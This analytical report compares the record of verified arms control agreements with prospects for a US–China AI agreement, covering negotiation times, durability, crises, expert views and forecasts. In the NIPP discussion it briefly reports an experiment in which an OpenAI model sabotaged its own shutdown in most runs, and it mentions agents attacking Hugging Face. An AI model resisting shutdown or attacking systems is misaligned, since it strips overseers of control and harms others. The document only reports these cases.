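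Once talks had started, four of the seven verified limits took less than three years to sign. Much of the delay came earlier, while governments waited for a way to check compliance that both sides could tolerate. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missile and bomber numbers, with inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union refused, partly because a freeze would have left it behind. According to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, American officials privately didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. Spy satellites then made inspectors unnecessary, but they could reliably detect silos and submarines, not the missiles themselves, so SALT I limited launchers. The two governments signed SALT I in 1972, about eight years after the freeze proposal, although the appendix dates it to 1979 and puts fifteen years between the two negotiations.

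Negotiators can also save time by leaving out whatever needs inspectors. The negotiators of the Partial Test Ban could not agree on how many inspections to allow for suspicious underground tremors, so they left out underground tests. A treaty that also covers those tests was not signed until 33 years later and is still not in force. The Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights as spying, and there was no treaty on such flights until 1992.

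New START took only a year to negotiate, but the two sides could reuse definitions, inspection procedures and experienced inspectors from START I. They also had a deadline, because START I expired in December 2009. A year is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long it takes to renew a verified limit, but a poor estimate of how long it takes to agree on a first one.

Verification could begin soon after a treaty took effect if negotiators had already written the procedures. INF inspections started a month after that treaty took effect, but under the NPT the International Atomic Energy Agency still had to negotiate separate inspection agreements with individual countries.

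### When to start the clock, and what to do with failures

The Partial Test Ban took over nine years counted from the first proposal, almost five from the first formal talks, and ten days from the opening of the final round in Moscow. The negotiators could not have finished that round so fast without the earlier years of argument, so the ten days alone do not show that governments can act quickly.

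The treaty on conventional forces in Europe shows the same problem. Its formal negotiation took 20 months, from March 1989 to November 1990, but many of the same countries had already spent more than fifteen years in talks on the same subject without reaching an agreement. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) blames that failure on a lack of high-level interest and on proposals that would have done little to address the threats the governments perceived.

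The first table also leaves out negotiations that failed. To see how much this matters, add five attempts at a verified limit:

- the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy;
- the first talks on conventional forces in Europe, from 1973 to 1989;
- the test ban talks of 1977–80;
- the anti-satellite talks that began in 1978;
- the attempt to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001.

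Counting these as never signed raises the median time from talks to signature from 2.9 years to about 11. Six of the twelve attempts, including the Comprehensive Test Ban, never put a limit into force.

Treating the failures this way is somewhat harsh, because two of them contributed to later treaties. The list is also incomplete, and a different choice of failures would give a different number. But a government entering talks doesn't know whether they will succeed, so a median based only on successes is too optimistic.

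### What the larger datasets count

The largest public database on past arms agreements is *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. It is described as covering arms control agreements since 1817. The Centre first released it in June 2024 and expanded it a year later. Several teams used it during a two-day research event in April 2026.

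*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Agreements at the third level only allow the parties to raise concerns, and those at the lowest have no oversight. Nearly 40% of the agreements were at the lowest level, more than at any other. The paper counts 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

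The decline is real, but the coding is rough. The team defines the top level as having an independent body, yet gives as examples SALT, INF and START, which the parties monitored themselves. The team also writes in one heading that 40% of regulated weapons have no oversight, but its analysis counts agreements. A single treaty can cover many weapons or few, so the percentage of weapons without oversight could be quite different.

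In a second project, *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues scored verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They gave the most weight to four of their six measures: the number of checking mechanisms, how deeply inspectors can look, whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover. The other two measures were the inspectors' independence and provisions for a state's own means of surveillance. START I scored 58.7, New START 56.8 and INF 53.7, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8.

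Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry between Washington and Moscow, which had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other. Agreements among many countries had weaker verification even when the weapons were just as dangerous. That is mildly encouraging for a bilateral AI deal, though the United States and China do not regard themselves as equals in AI.

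Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* has the broadest count, with about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly seven per decade. It includes any formal written limit on military capabilities or behaviour, even terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles. By this definition, arms control agreements are only slightly more common than wars between states.

Vaynman's earlier article with Coe calls arms control "exceedingly rare" but doesn't count agreements, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Its three case studies cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how often rivals agree. Coe and Vaynman observe that most agreements date from the later twentieth century, and they suspect that satellites and electronic surveillance helped.

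Calculating a success rate for arms control negotiations requires data on the ones that failed. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* includes a dataset of all agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where they exist. Nelson's dataset covers 42 successful and unsuccessful negotiations between 1945 and 2010, and codes factors related to risk and uncertainty. She finds that modest aims help negotiators finish sooner but tend to produce agreements that don't last, such as SALT I. She thinks agreements last longer when they combine many provisions, including regular exchanges of information that keep reassuring each side as conditions change.

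### What crises did

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped produce two agreements within a year. The superpowers signed the hotline memorandum eight months later and the Partial Test Ban Treaty two months after that. But the United States had proposed a hotline six months before the crisis, and governments had been arguing about a test ban since the 1950s. The crisis persuaded leaders to accept ideas that officials had already worked on.

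Chernobyl led to an agreement even faster. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September countries were signing the accident notification convention. The convention is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel. It shows that governments can accept a duty to warn within months of an accident, at least when one government's secrecy has plainly harmed its neighbours.

Other crises caused delays. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the United States put off the SALT talks for more than a year. The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 led President Carter to ask the Senate to set aside SALT II, which he had signed that June. When American missiles arrived in Europe in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks.

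Crises seem to have led to agreements when they showed a danger to both sides rather than making one side look like the aggressor. The players in RAND's exercises made a similar distinction when they decided how to treat China after an attack. None of the crises produced a verified limit within a year, so the quick agreements of 1963 and 1986 are weak evidence of how soon an alarming event could lead to inspections.

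#### Do rivals need good relations first?

Wan, Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a moment of mutual vulnerability. Others doubt that trust is necessary. The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* argues that Cold War limits rested on verification and reciprocal restraint. An article in War on the Rocks points out that states have signed agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good. President Nixon, for example, signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering harbours mined in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

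The timing of the later treaties somewhat supports the case for better relations. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* finds that the collapse of the Soviet Union removed a major obstacle and made it relatively easy to cut strategic weapons. Relations then worsened, and the cuts became harder to sustain. The historian James Cameron therefore wants leaders to make arms control part of a wider political accommodation. On this evidence, hostile governments can sign one agreement, but they probably need better relations to sign a long series of them.

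Political upheaval, which Vaynman emphasises, makes a rival's intentions harder to judge, so a risk that had seemed foolish may become worth taking. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers wrote to each other about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's defeat in the midterm elections. American officials, in turn, were unsure whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere. In September 1987, three months before Reagan signed the INF Treaty, his advisers were still arguing about verification at a meeting with him.

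According to Vaynman, such doubts lead to two kinds of agreement. Governments that have been cooperating informally write down their understanding and add light reporting, while those that expect each other to cheat agree only with strict monitoring, as in the INF Treaty. The United States and China are closer to the second case, so political upheaval in either country would help bring about an AI limit only if strict monitoring were available by then.

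### Ratification and changes of government

For the seven verified limits, the median wait between signature and entry into force was 20 months. SALT I took five months and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years. The Soviet Union dissolved shortly after START I reached the US Senate, and settling the obligations of the four successor states that held Soviet weapons took until December 1994.

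The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the most discouraging precedent for the United States and China. Both countries signed it in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until both ratify it.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) used the Uppsala database to examine why states sign agreements that they never ratify. It tested whether failure to ratify was related to the number of verification mechanisms, whether the agreement had procedures for disputes, and whether it had two parties or many. None of these relationships was statistically significant, though agreements with more verification had slightly fewer missing ratifications.

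The analysis covers only agreements that governments had already negotiated, so it misses the ones that fell apart because a government refused inspection. Strict inspections may therefore still be politically difficult. The analysis is better evidence that, once leaders have accepted the checks, the number of checks is not what usually stops ratification.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that domestic politics is the more likely cause, although their data cannot prove it. In the United States, the main hurdle is the two-thirds Senate vote. For China, they point to strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. In any country, a longer wait makes a change of government before ratification more likely.

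A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule, but the alternatives have drawbacks. Nixon submitted SALT I's five-year freeze on missile launchers to both houses of Congress, where it needed only simple majorities. The Obama administration made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a political agreement, which needed no ratification, and President Trump left it in 2018. Presidents can also leave ratified treaties, as George W. Bush did with SALT I's missile defence treaty in 2002 and Trump did with the INF Treaty in 2019. All three withdrawals came under a Republican president who had succeeded a Democrat.

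### How long agreements lasted

To turn the 48% ten-year risk reported for Plan A's deal into an annual one, suppose that the danger is the same every year and call it *h*. A 52% chance of surviving ten years then means

(1 − *h*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.52, so *h* = 1 − 0.52<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.063, or 6.3% a year.

At that rate, half of all such deals would fail within 10.6 years. About 38% would last fifteen years and 14% would last thirty.

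One can estimate a comparable rate for past limits by dividing the number that ended by the total years they were in force. The table counts the two parts of SALT I separately and leaves out the Comprehensive Test Ban, which has never been in force.

| Group | Agreements | Total years in force | Endings | Rate per year | Implied chance of ending within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian verified limits | 5 | 96 | 5 | 5.2% | 41% |
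| The same, with the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention | 7 | 182 | 5 | 2.7% | 24% |
| Plan A, authors' estimate | – | – | – | 6.3% | 48% |

Plan A's estimate is therefore only slightly more pessimistic than the record of verified arms limits between Washington and Moscow. Including the Iran deal, counted from its implementation in January 2016 to the American withdrawal, raises the rate to 6.1%, almost exactly Plan A's figure.

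The close match is partly a coincidence, because the chance of a treaty ending was not the same every year. Only one of the five, the launcher freeze, ended within ten years, and it was planned to last five. START I and New START each ran for fifteen years and then expired. The missile defence treaty and the INF Treaty each lasted about thirty years before a government withdrew. Negotiators who want a limit to last until a particular date should therefore worry more about expiry dates and elections than about the average yearly risk.

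The comparison also depends on what counts as failure, because Plan A's figure includes serious impairment, and a treaty can stop working long before it ends. By that standard, New START was seriously impaired after nine years, when inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 removed the last binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic forces.

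Some agreements last because they require little of their members. *Trust but Quantify* gave its four highest verification scores to START I, New START, INF and the Iran deal, none of which is still working. The Biological Weapons Convention, Antarctic Treaty and Seabed Treaty scored low, and all three are still in force. But the Biological Weapons Convention has not reliably stopped its members from developing biological weapons in its more than fifty years. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining.

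NIPP claims that hostile authoritarian states typically violate limits once they become inconvenient. The biological programme and the American accusation that Russia tested a missile banned by the INF Treaty both fit this claim. But democracies also abandon limits they find inconvenient, as the United States did when it left the missile defence treaty and the Iran deal, although it announced these withdrawals instead of cheating in secret.

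Some earlier European agreements ended sooner, and others lasted much longer. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* analyses 22 agreements made since the First World War. According to Lippert's appendix to the study, the Anglo-German naval treaty of 1935 lasted four years, and the Finnish–Soviet peace of 1940 lasted one, ending when Finland joined Germany in attacking the Soviet Union. The Montreux Convention of 1936, which governs warships in the Turkish straits, is still in effect. Turkey controls the straits and has a clear interest in keeping the limits, and few other arms agreements have such an enforcer. It has applied the rules carefully, and no state has tried to take control of the straits by force.

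### The record between the United States and China

The United States and China have never agreed to a verified bilateral arms limit. They have made several agreements about communication and behaviour, but these have been easier to sign than to use.

In January 1998, the US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air but made no provision for emergency calls. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island three years later, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would take their calls.

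The two countries added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Chinese government had already suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings resumed in April 2024. The Moscow–Washington hotline, by contrast, carried messages between the leaders during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

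A common explanation is that Chinese leaders think crisis channels make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, which those leaders want to discourage. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger. The first reason may apply less to AI accidents, which could start in either country and harm both, but China could refuse a call about an AI accident just as easily to show anger.

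Xi proposed the 2014 memoranda when he met President Obama in June 2013, and the two governments concluded them 17 months later. One covers advance notice of major military activities and the other covers conduct when ships meet, with rules for aircraft added in 2015. They did not prevent dangerous encounters for long. In October 2023, the Pentagon said that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. That is the American count. China blames American patrols, and the memoranda gave neither government a neutral way to settle the dispute.

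#### The cyber commitment of 2015

In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials had pressed China on this for years, but the final bargaining took only a few weeks. It came after the United States threatened sanctions and shortly before Xi was due in Washington.

At first, China seemed to comply. The US security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. American indictments of Chinese officers, Xi's reorganisation of the military and a shift to stealthier methods could all have contributed, so it is unclear how much the commitment itself achieved.

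Whatever the cause, the improvement did not last. In 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded that China was clearly or probably breaching this promise and similar ones to Australia and Germany. That November, a senior US National Security Agency official said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. By then the two countries were in a trade war. The commitment was useful for perhaps two or three years. It had no procedure for deciding whether a particular theft was commercial espionage, which it banned, or ordinary spying, which it allowed.

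#### Nuclear talks

The United States and China held rare talks on nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023. The American side wanted to discuss how to reduce risk and how China could be more open about its growing arsenal. Eight months later, in July 2024, China suspended the talks before a second round in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, an issue unrelated to what the negotiators had discussed.

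## What analysts and forecasters expect

Most analysts think small agreements on AI are more likely than large ones. They disagree about whether small agreements lead to bigger ones, and about whether the United States should want a verified limit. Few give numerical forecasts, and the forecasts that exist depend heavily on what counts as an agreement.

### Starting with narrow steps

Before the Shenzhen summit, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest result would be a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no major breakthrough but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

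In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) makes the fullest case for starting this way. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and the talks would help both do it better. In his example, a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

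These talks would not require trust. American officials can't simply believe a Chinese claim of careful testing, but Sheehan thinks a long technical discussion soon shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. With no information, each government would assume the other was ignoring safety to win.

A government can understand the risks of AI and still race to develop it. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. This is a serious weakness in the approach, because rivals have usually needed years to negotiate a first verified limit.

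Supporters of narrow steps also disagree about how narrow they should be. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted regular exchanges between technical experts, without aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. Writing in July, they considered Paul Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase. Ten weeks later, the presidents announced an incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander underestimated how soon leaders would promise a way to warn each other, but they were only partly wrong, because the two governments still have no public red lines.

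#### Keeping chips out of the talks

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the failure of the Geneva talks partly to who attended. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Carnegie therefore recommends rejecting any deal that trades chips for safety promises. Sheehan agrees, because he thinks a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly.

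The actual dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so the same officials handle the subjects these analysts want to separate. A dialogue that can't discuss chips may be good for exchanging advice, but it is a poor place to negotiate a limit on AI, because access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return.

#### A poll of former officials

For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Kimmel polled two groups before the September summit: seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people who work on AI safety or join "Track II" dialogues (unofficial meetings between experts). Kimmel asked them to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

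Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The topics that scored highest on feasibility and value combined were nuclear risk, AI-enabled chemical and biological threats, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors.

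These ratings are not probabilities, and the sample is very small. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating by two points, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3. Kimmel also found the participants through professional contacts and referrals.

The gap between the groups is still plausible, because the officials have seen talks collapse over unrelated disputes, while people who join unofficial (Track II) dialogues probably believe in them already. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. Participants can explore an idea without committing a government to it, so they can find promising topics more easily but learn less about what governments will sign. The officials' experience seems the better guide to what governments will sign, although most of it comes from subjects other than AI.

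### A ceiling on the relationship

Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship can support, but he also proposes a way to raise that limit. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that the Chinese government will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls, which he considers the only way to change China's calculations. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he hopes for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

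McGuire's judgement of what is currently possible has held up well. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the Shenzhen summit. The summit produced oral promises, which are known only from American accounts.

His plan for changing Chinese calculations is more doubtful. Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that tighter controls only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If that is right, the controls gradually destroy the leverage they provide. A bigger American lead might also make the United States less willing to accept limits. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more leeway to approve talks, but it also gives him little reason to accept a cap.

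The November 2026 chip rule will test McGuire's plan. He will look right if China responds over the next year by offering specific constraints on its own companies, but he should reconsider if it suspends the dialogue or closes the gap with its own chips.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* focuses on a different obstacle, arguing that neither government has an institutional structure that combines the ability to evaluate models, authority over national security and access to top leaders. This diagnosis is more hopeful because each government could build such a structure without waiting for relations to improve.

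Some analysts also think that even the present level of cooperation may not last through 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA after Shenzhen that time to preserve the détente was running out, and he expected more tit-for-tat measures once the new Congress convened. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said that a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably cross a major Chinese red line.

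### Arms control as a mistake

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should not seek any limit on AI. They call arms control for AI a "category error" because arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory.

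They also expect China to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, but the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it, so China would catch up while the United States stood still.

Like the "dead zone" argument, this objection is weaker against a limit on training than against rules on how people use a model. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time is not suited to inspections or ceilings either. Yet they want strict controls on hardware, cloud access and chips already in circulation. Those controls would require much of the same tracking as the treaty, without any help from the Chinese government, and would also fail if nobody could find the chips.

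The asymmetry in enforcement is a better argument, because a treaty that relied on each country to police itself would favour whichever government was more willing to cheat. This is a good reason to insist on intrusive verification, but it rules out a treaty only if such verification is impossible. Dodge and Hochberg call it "almost impossible" against an adversary, based mainly on history and the nature of the Chinese system. Only a record of China accepting intrusive checks would seriously challenge that claim, and China has no such record with the United States.

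They cite estimates that Western control over critical inputs will lose half its force in five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten. Their alternative, denial, would therefore buy time until perhaps the mid-2030s, after which the United States would have less to bargain with. They also cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow shutdown. They take such behaviour seriously but still recommend going as fast as possible, without explaining how speed would solve that problem.

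The paper states that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the "category error" argument, working from a conversation with one of its authors. This makes the section weaker evidence of what arms control specialists independently believe, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Some supporters of cooperation also doubt arms control, but they see options besides a nuclear-style treaty and a race. Kreps and colleagues found that contributors to their collection broadly agreed that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Miles Brundage nevertheless wants baseline standards with verification, and Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel".

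### A deal once leaders are alarmed

Scher and colleagues, like the Plan A team, accept that governments would refuse a verified limit today, but they expect leaders to change their minds if AI becomes frightening enough. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* urges Trump and Xi to sign a treaty banning the development of unsafe AI, partly to avoid the standoff Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, in which rivals threaten each other with sabotage. The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as unsafe.

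Events in 2026 give some support to the idea that alarm matters. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks. By 19 May, China's foreign ministry had confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to an official AI dialogue, although the White House had left AI out of its fact sheet. The two leaders agreed to the dialogue before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

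But alarm also made the United States more protective. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June, the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and a related model, and later lifted the restriction only for the related model. These actions are consistent with officials seeing Mythos as both a danger to everyone and a valuable weapon. A more powerful model could strengthen both views, so it is unclear whether greater alarm would bring the countries closer to agreeing on a limit.

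MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites official documents, including the Bletchley Declaration and China's action plan for global AI governance, as evidence that China might be willing to make an agreement. These documents show that China is prepared to say publicly that AI needs international governance, but none of them commits it to a cap or to foreign inspectors.

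People who expect a major deal rely on forecasts of what AI will do and on analogies with earlier crises, so they can be right about the technology but misjudge how the two governments will respond. If a severe AI accident that both governments understood led only to another dialogue, that would be strong evidence against their view. A successful joint trial of verification equipment would be evidence for it, and against the view that US–China cooperation has already gone as far as it can.

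### What Chinese analysts would accept

Chinese scholars also mostly recommend narrow steps, but they worry about different things. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, summarises several essays published around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She recommends exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint or parallel exercises, agreement on terminology and a channel for incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the Lima promise about nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to add practical rules for assessing risk. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the countries would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

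Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports, testing methods and deepfake detection if they are mutual. She writes that China would not accept a passive role in reviews of technology or risk that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using safety as a general excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and wants the Global South to take part in governance.

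These conditions are compatible with Sheehan's parallel approach, and even with American and Chinese teams testing models in the same way. They would be harder to reconcile with a deal in which the United States wrote the thresholds or pressed China to close its open models. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly warn that China would see pressure on open models as an indirect attempt to hold back its industry.

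China also distrusts American hardware. Fudan University reports that the conditions on US chip sales have increased Chinese concern about tampering and back doors. A verification system built into American chips would raise the same concern. It would be easier for China to accept separate devices that each government builds for itself, as Cankaya proposes.

Some Chinese experts take catastrophic risks seriously. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems, and cited Mythos as an example of rapid progress. It argued that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead other countries towards effective governance. Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS) also argues that neither country can manage the most serious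 risks alone. But the proposals in Concordia AI's summary do not include a cap on training or foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. This fits Friedman's argument that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still reject inspection.

It is hard to tell how closely these scholars reflect government thinking. Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports on an essay in which the scholar Da Wei saw a "rare opportunity" to stop relations from deteriorating below a certain point. A former head of China analysis at the CIA thought the Chinese government had probably approved the essay. If so, such essays help show what officials are willing to discuss, but they may leave out private disagreements. They are also poor evidence of what China would concede in a negotiation, since a government rarely publishes its final offer in advance. An American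 proposal that put equal duties on both countries would test China's willingness to make concessions better than another conference would.

### Published probabilities

There are few numerical forecasts of US–China AI agreements. The most relevant comes from Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's predictions. On 4 June 2026, the combined forecast from 144 people gave a 9% chance that the two countries would reach an agreement before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. This was after the May summit but before the presidents announced the incident channel, which does not limit frontier AI development.

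Older questions were about treaties. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) stood at 19% for 2030 in July 2025, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed the same question at 16% in August 2025. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* was about signing a treaty rather than being party to one, and stood at 35% in January 2025.

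Manifold, a play-money prediction market, also has two relevant questions. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* resolves yes only if there is a halt above some threshold with serious enforcement, so voluntary guidelines don't count. *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) resolves yes only if the two countries jointly commit to a named set of tests or technical standards, endorsed by cabinet-level officials or their deputies.

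| Source | Event | Date of forecast | Participants | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
| Metaculus | Both "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" | July 2025 | Not given | 19% by 2030; 30% by 2035; 40% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | Same | August 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030; 25% by 2035 |
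| Metaculus | Both sign such a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35% by 2030; 59% by 2035; 71% by 2040 |
| Manifold | Enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 | Undated | Very few | 23% |
| Manifold | Joint US–China commitment to a specific safety benchmark by the end of 2027 | April 2026 | None | 25% opening price; 7% by its creator's estimate |

The need for ratification probably explains part of the gap between 35% and 19%, because a country can sign a treaty and never become a party to it. The gap may also reflect the six months between the forecasts and the very small size of at least one of the groups. Both questions count treaties that only monitor AI, so an agreement to exchange data could qualify even if it set no limits on AI.

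Manifold's 23% for a moratorium by the end of 2033 is harder to believe. It is close to the 25% that Metaculus gave a treaty by 2035, though halting frontier AI is far more demanding than a treaty that might only require monitoring. The Manifold market has so few traders that a single enthusiast can move the probability a long way.

The 25% figure for a shared benchmark is uninformative because nobody had traded on it. The 7% forecast does come with reasons, but an automated forecasting system produced it before the governments had agreed to restart talks. It also depends heavily on strict terms. Near-identical statements that the two governments publish within 24 hours count as a joint document, so the September texts might have met that condition, but they would still have failed because they named no tests.

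Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*, a market with seven traders and $72 of bets, set much looser terms. It required only a definitive announcement of any official AI dialogue by 22 May 2026. The September summit would have met those terms if the deadline had been later.

High and low forecasts can therefore both be right when they are about different outcomes. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance of at least one more US–China announcement about AI by the end of 2028 and accepts Metaculus's 9% chance of a limit. If a third of such limits had working verification by then, they would put the chance of a verified limit at 3%.

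More specific questions would make forecasts more useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) described a project in which Metaculus's professional forecasters estimated whether particular confidence-building measures between the United States and China would succeed. For the present talks, forecasters could, for example, estimate the chance that both governments will name contact points for the incident channel by mid-2027, or test verification equipment together by the end of 2028.

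## Weighing scenarios against base rates

In Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, about three years from now. Past verified limits took a median of more than eleven years to get from the first proposal to entry into force. Psychologists have tested how people predict the future from scenarios and from past cases, and their results help in deciding how much weight to give each.

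### Why detail is persuasive

The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. Adding a step to a scenario therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, but people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely.

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both. The gap was smaller for a similar pair of questions about oil. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the invasion gave people a convincing cause for the suspension, and that people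 then judged how well the invasion would explain the suspension instead of how likely both were.

The analysts who read about Poland may have had good reason to give a higher number, since they had learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group may not have considered. If so, the other group's estimate was too low. Either way, the estimates depended heavily on which story the analysts had read.

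Merely imagining an event can have a similar effect. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game but didn't change their predictions of the team's record, which suggests that the effect doesn't always occur. In both experiments, asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference.

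Plan A has dated events and statistics for every year, and this detail is likely to make a deal easier for readers to imagine, and so seem more probable. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that working out a scenario in painstaking detail can also lead writers to overestimate its likelihood.

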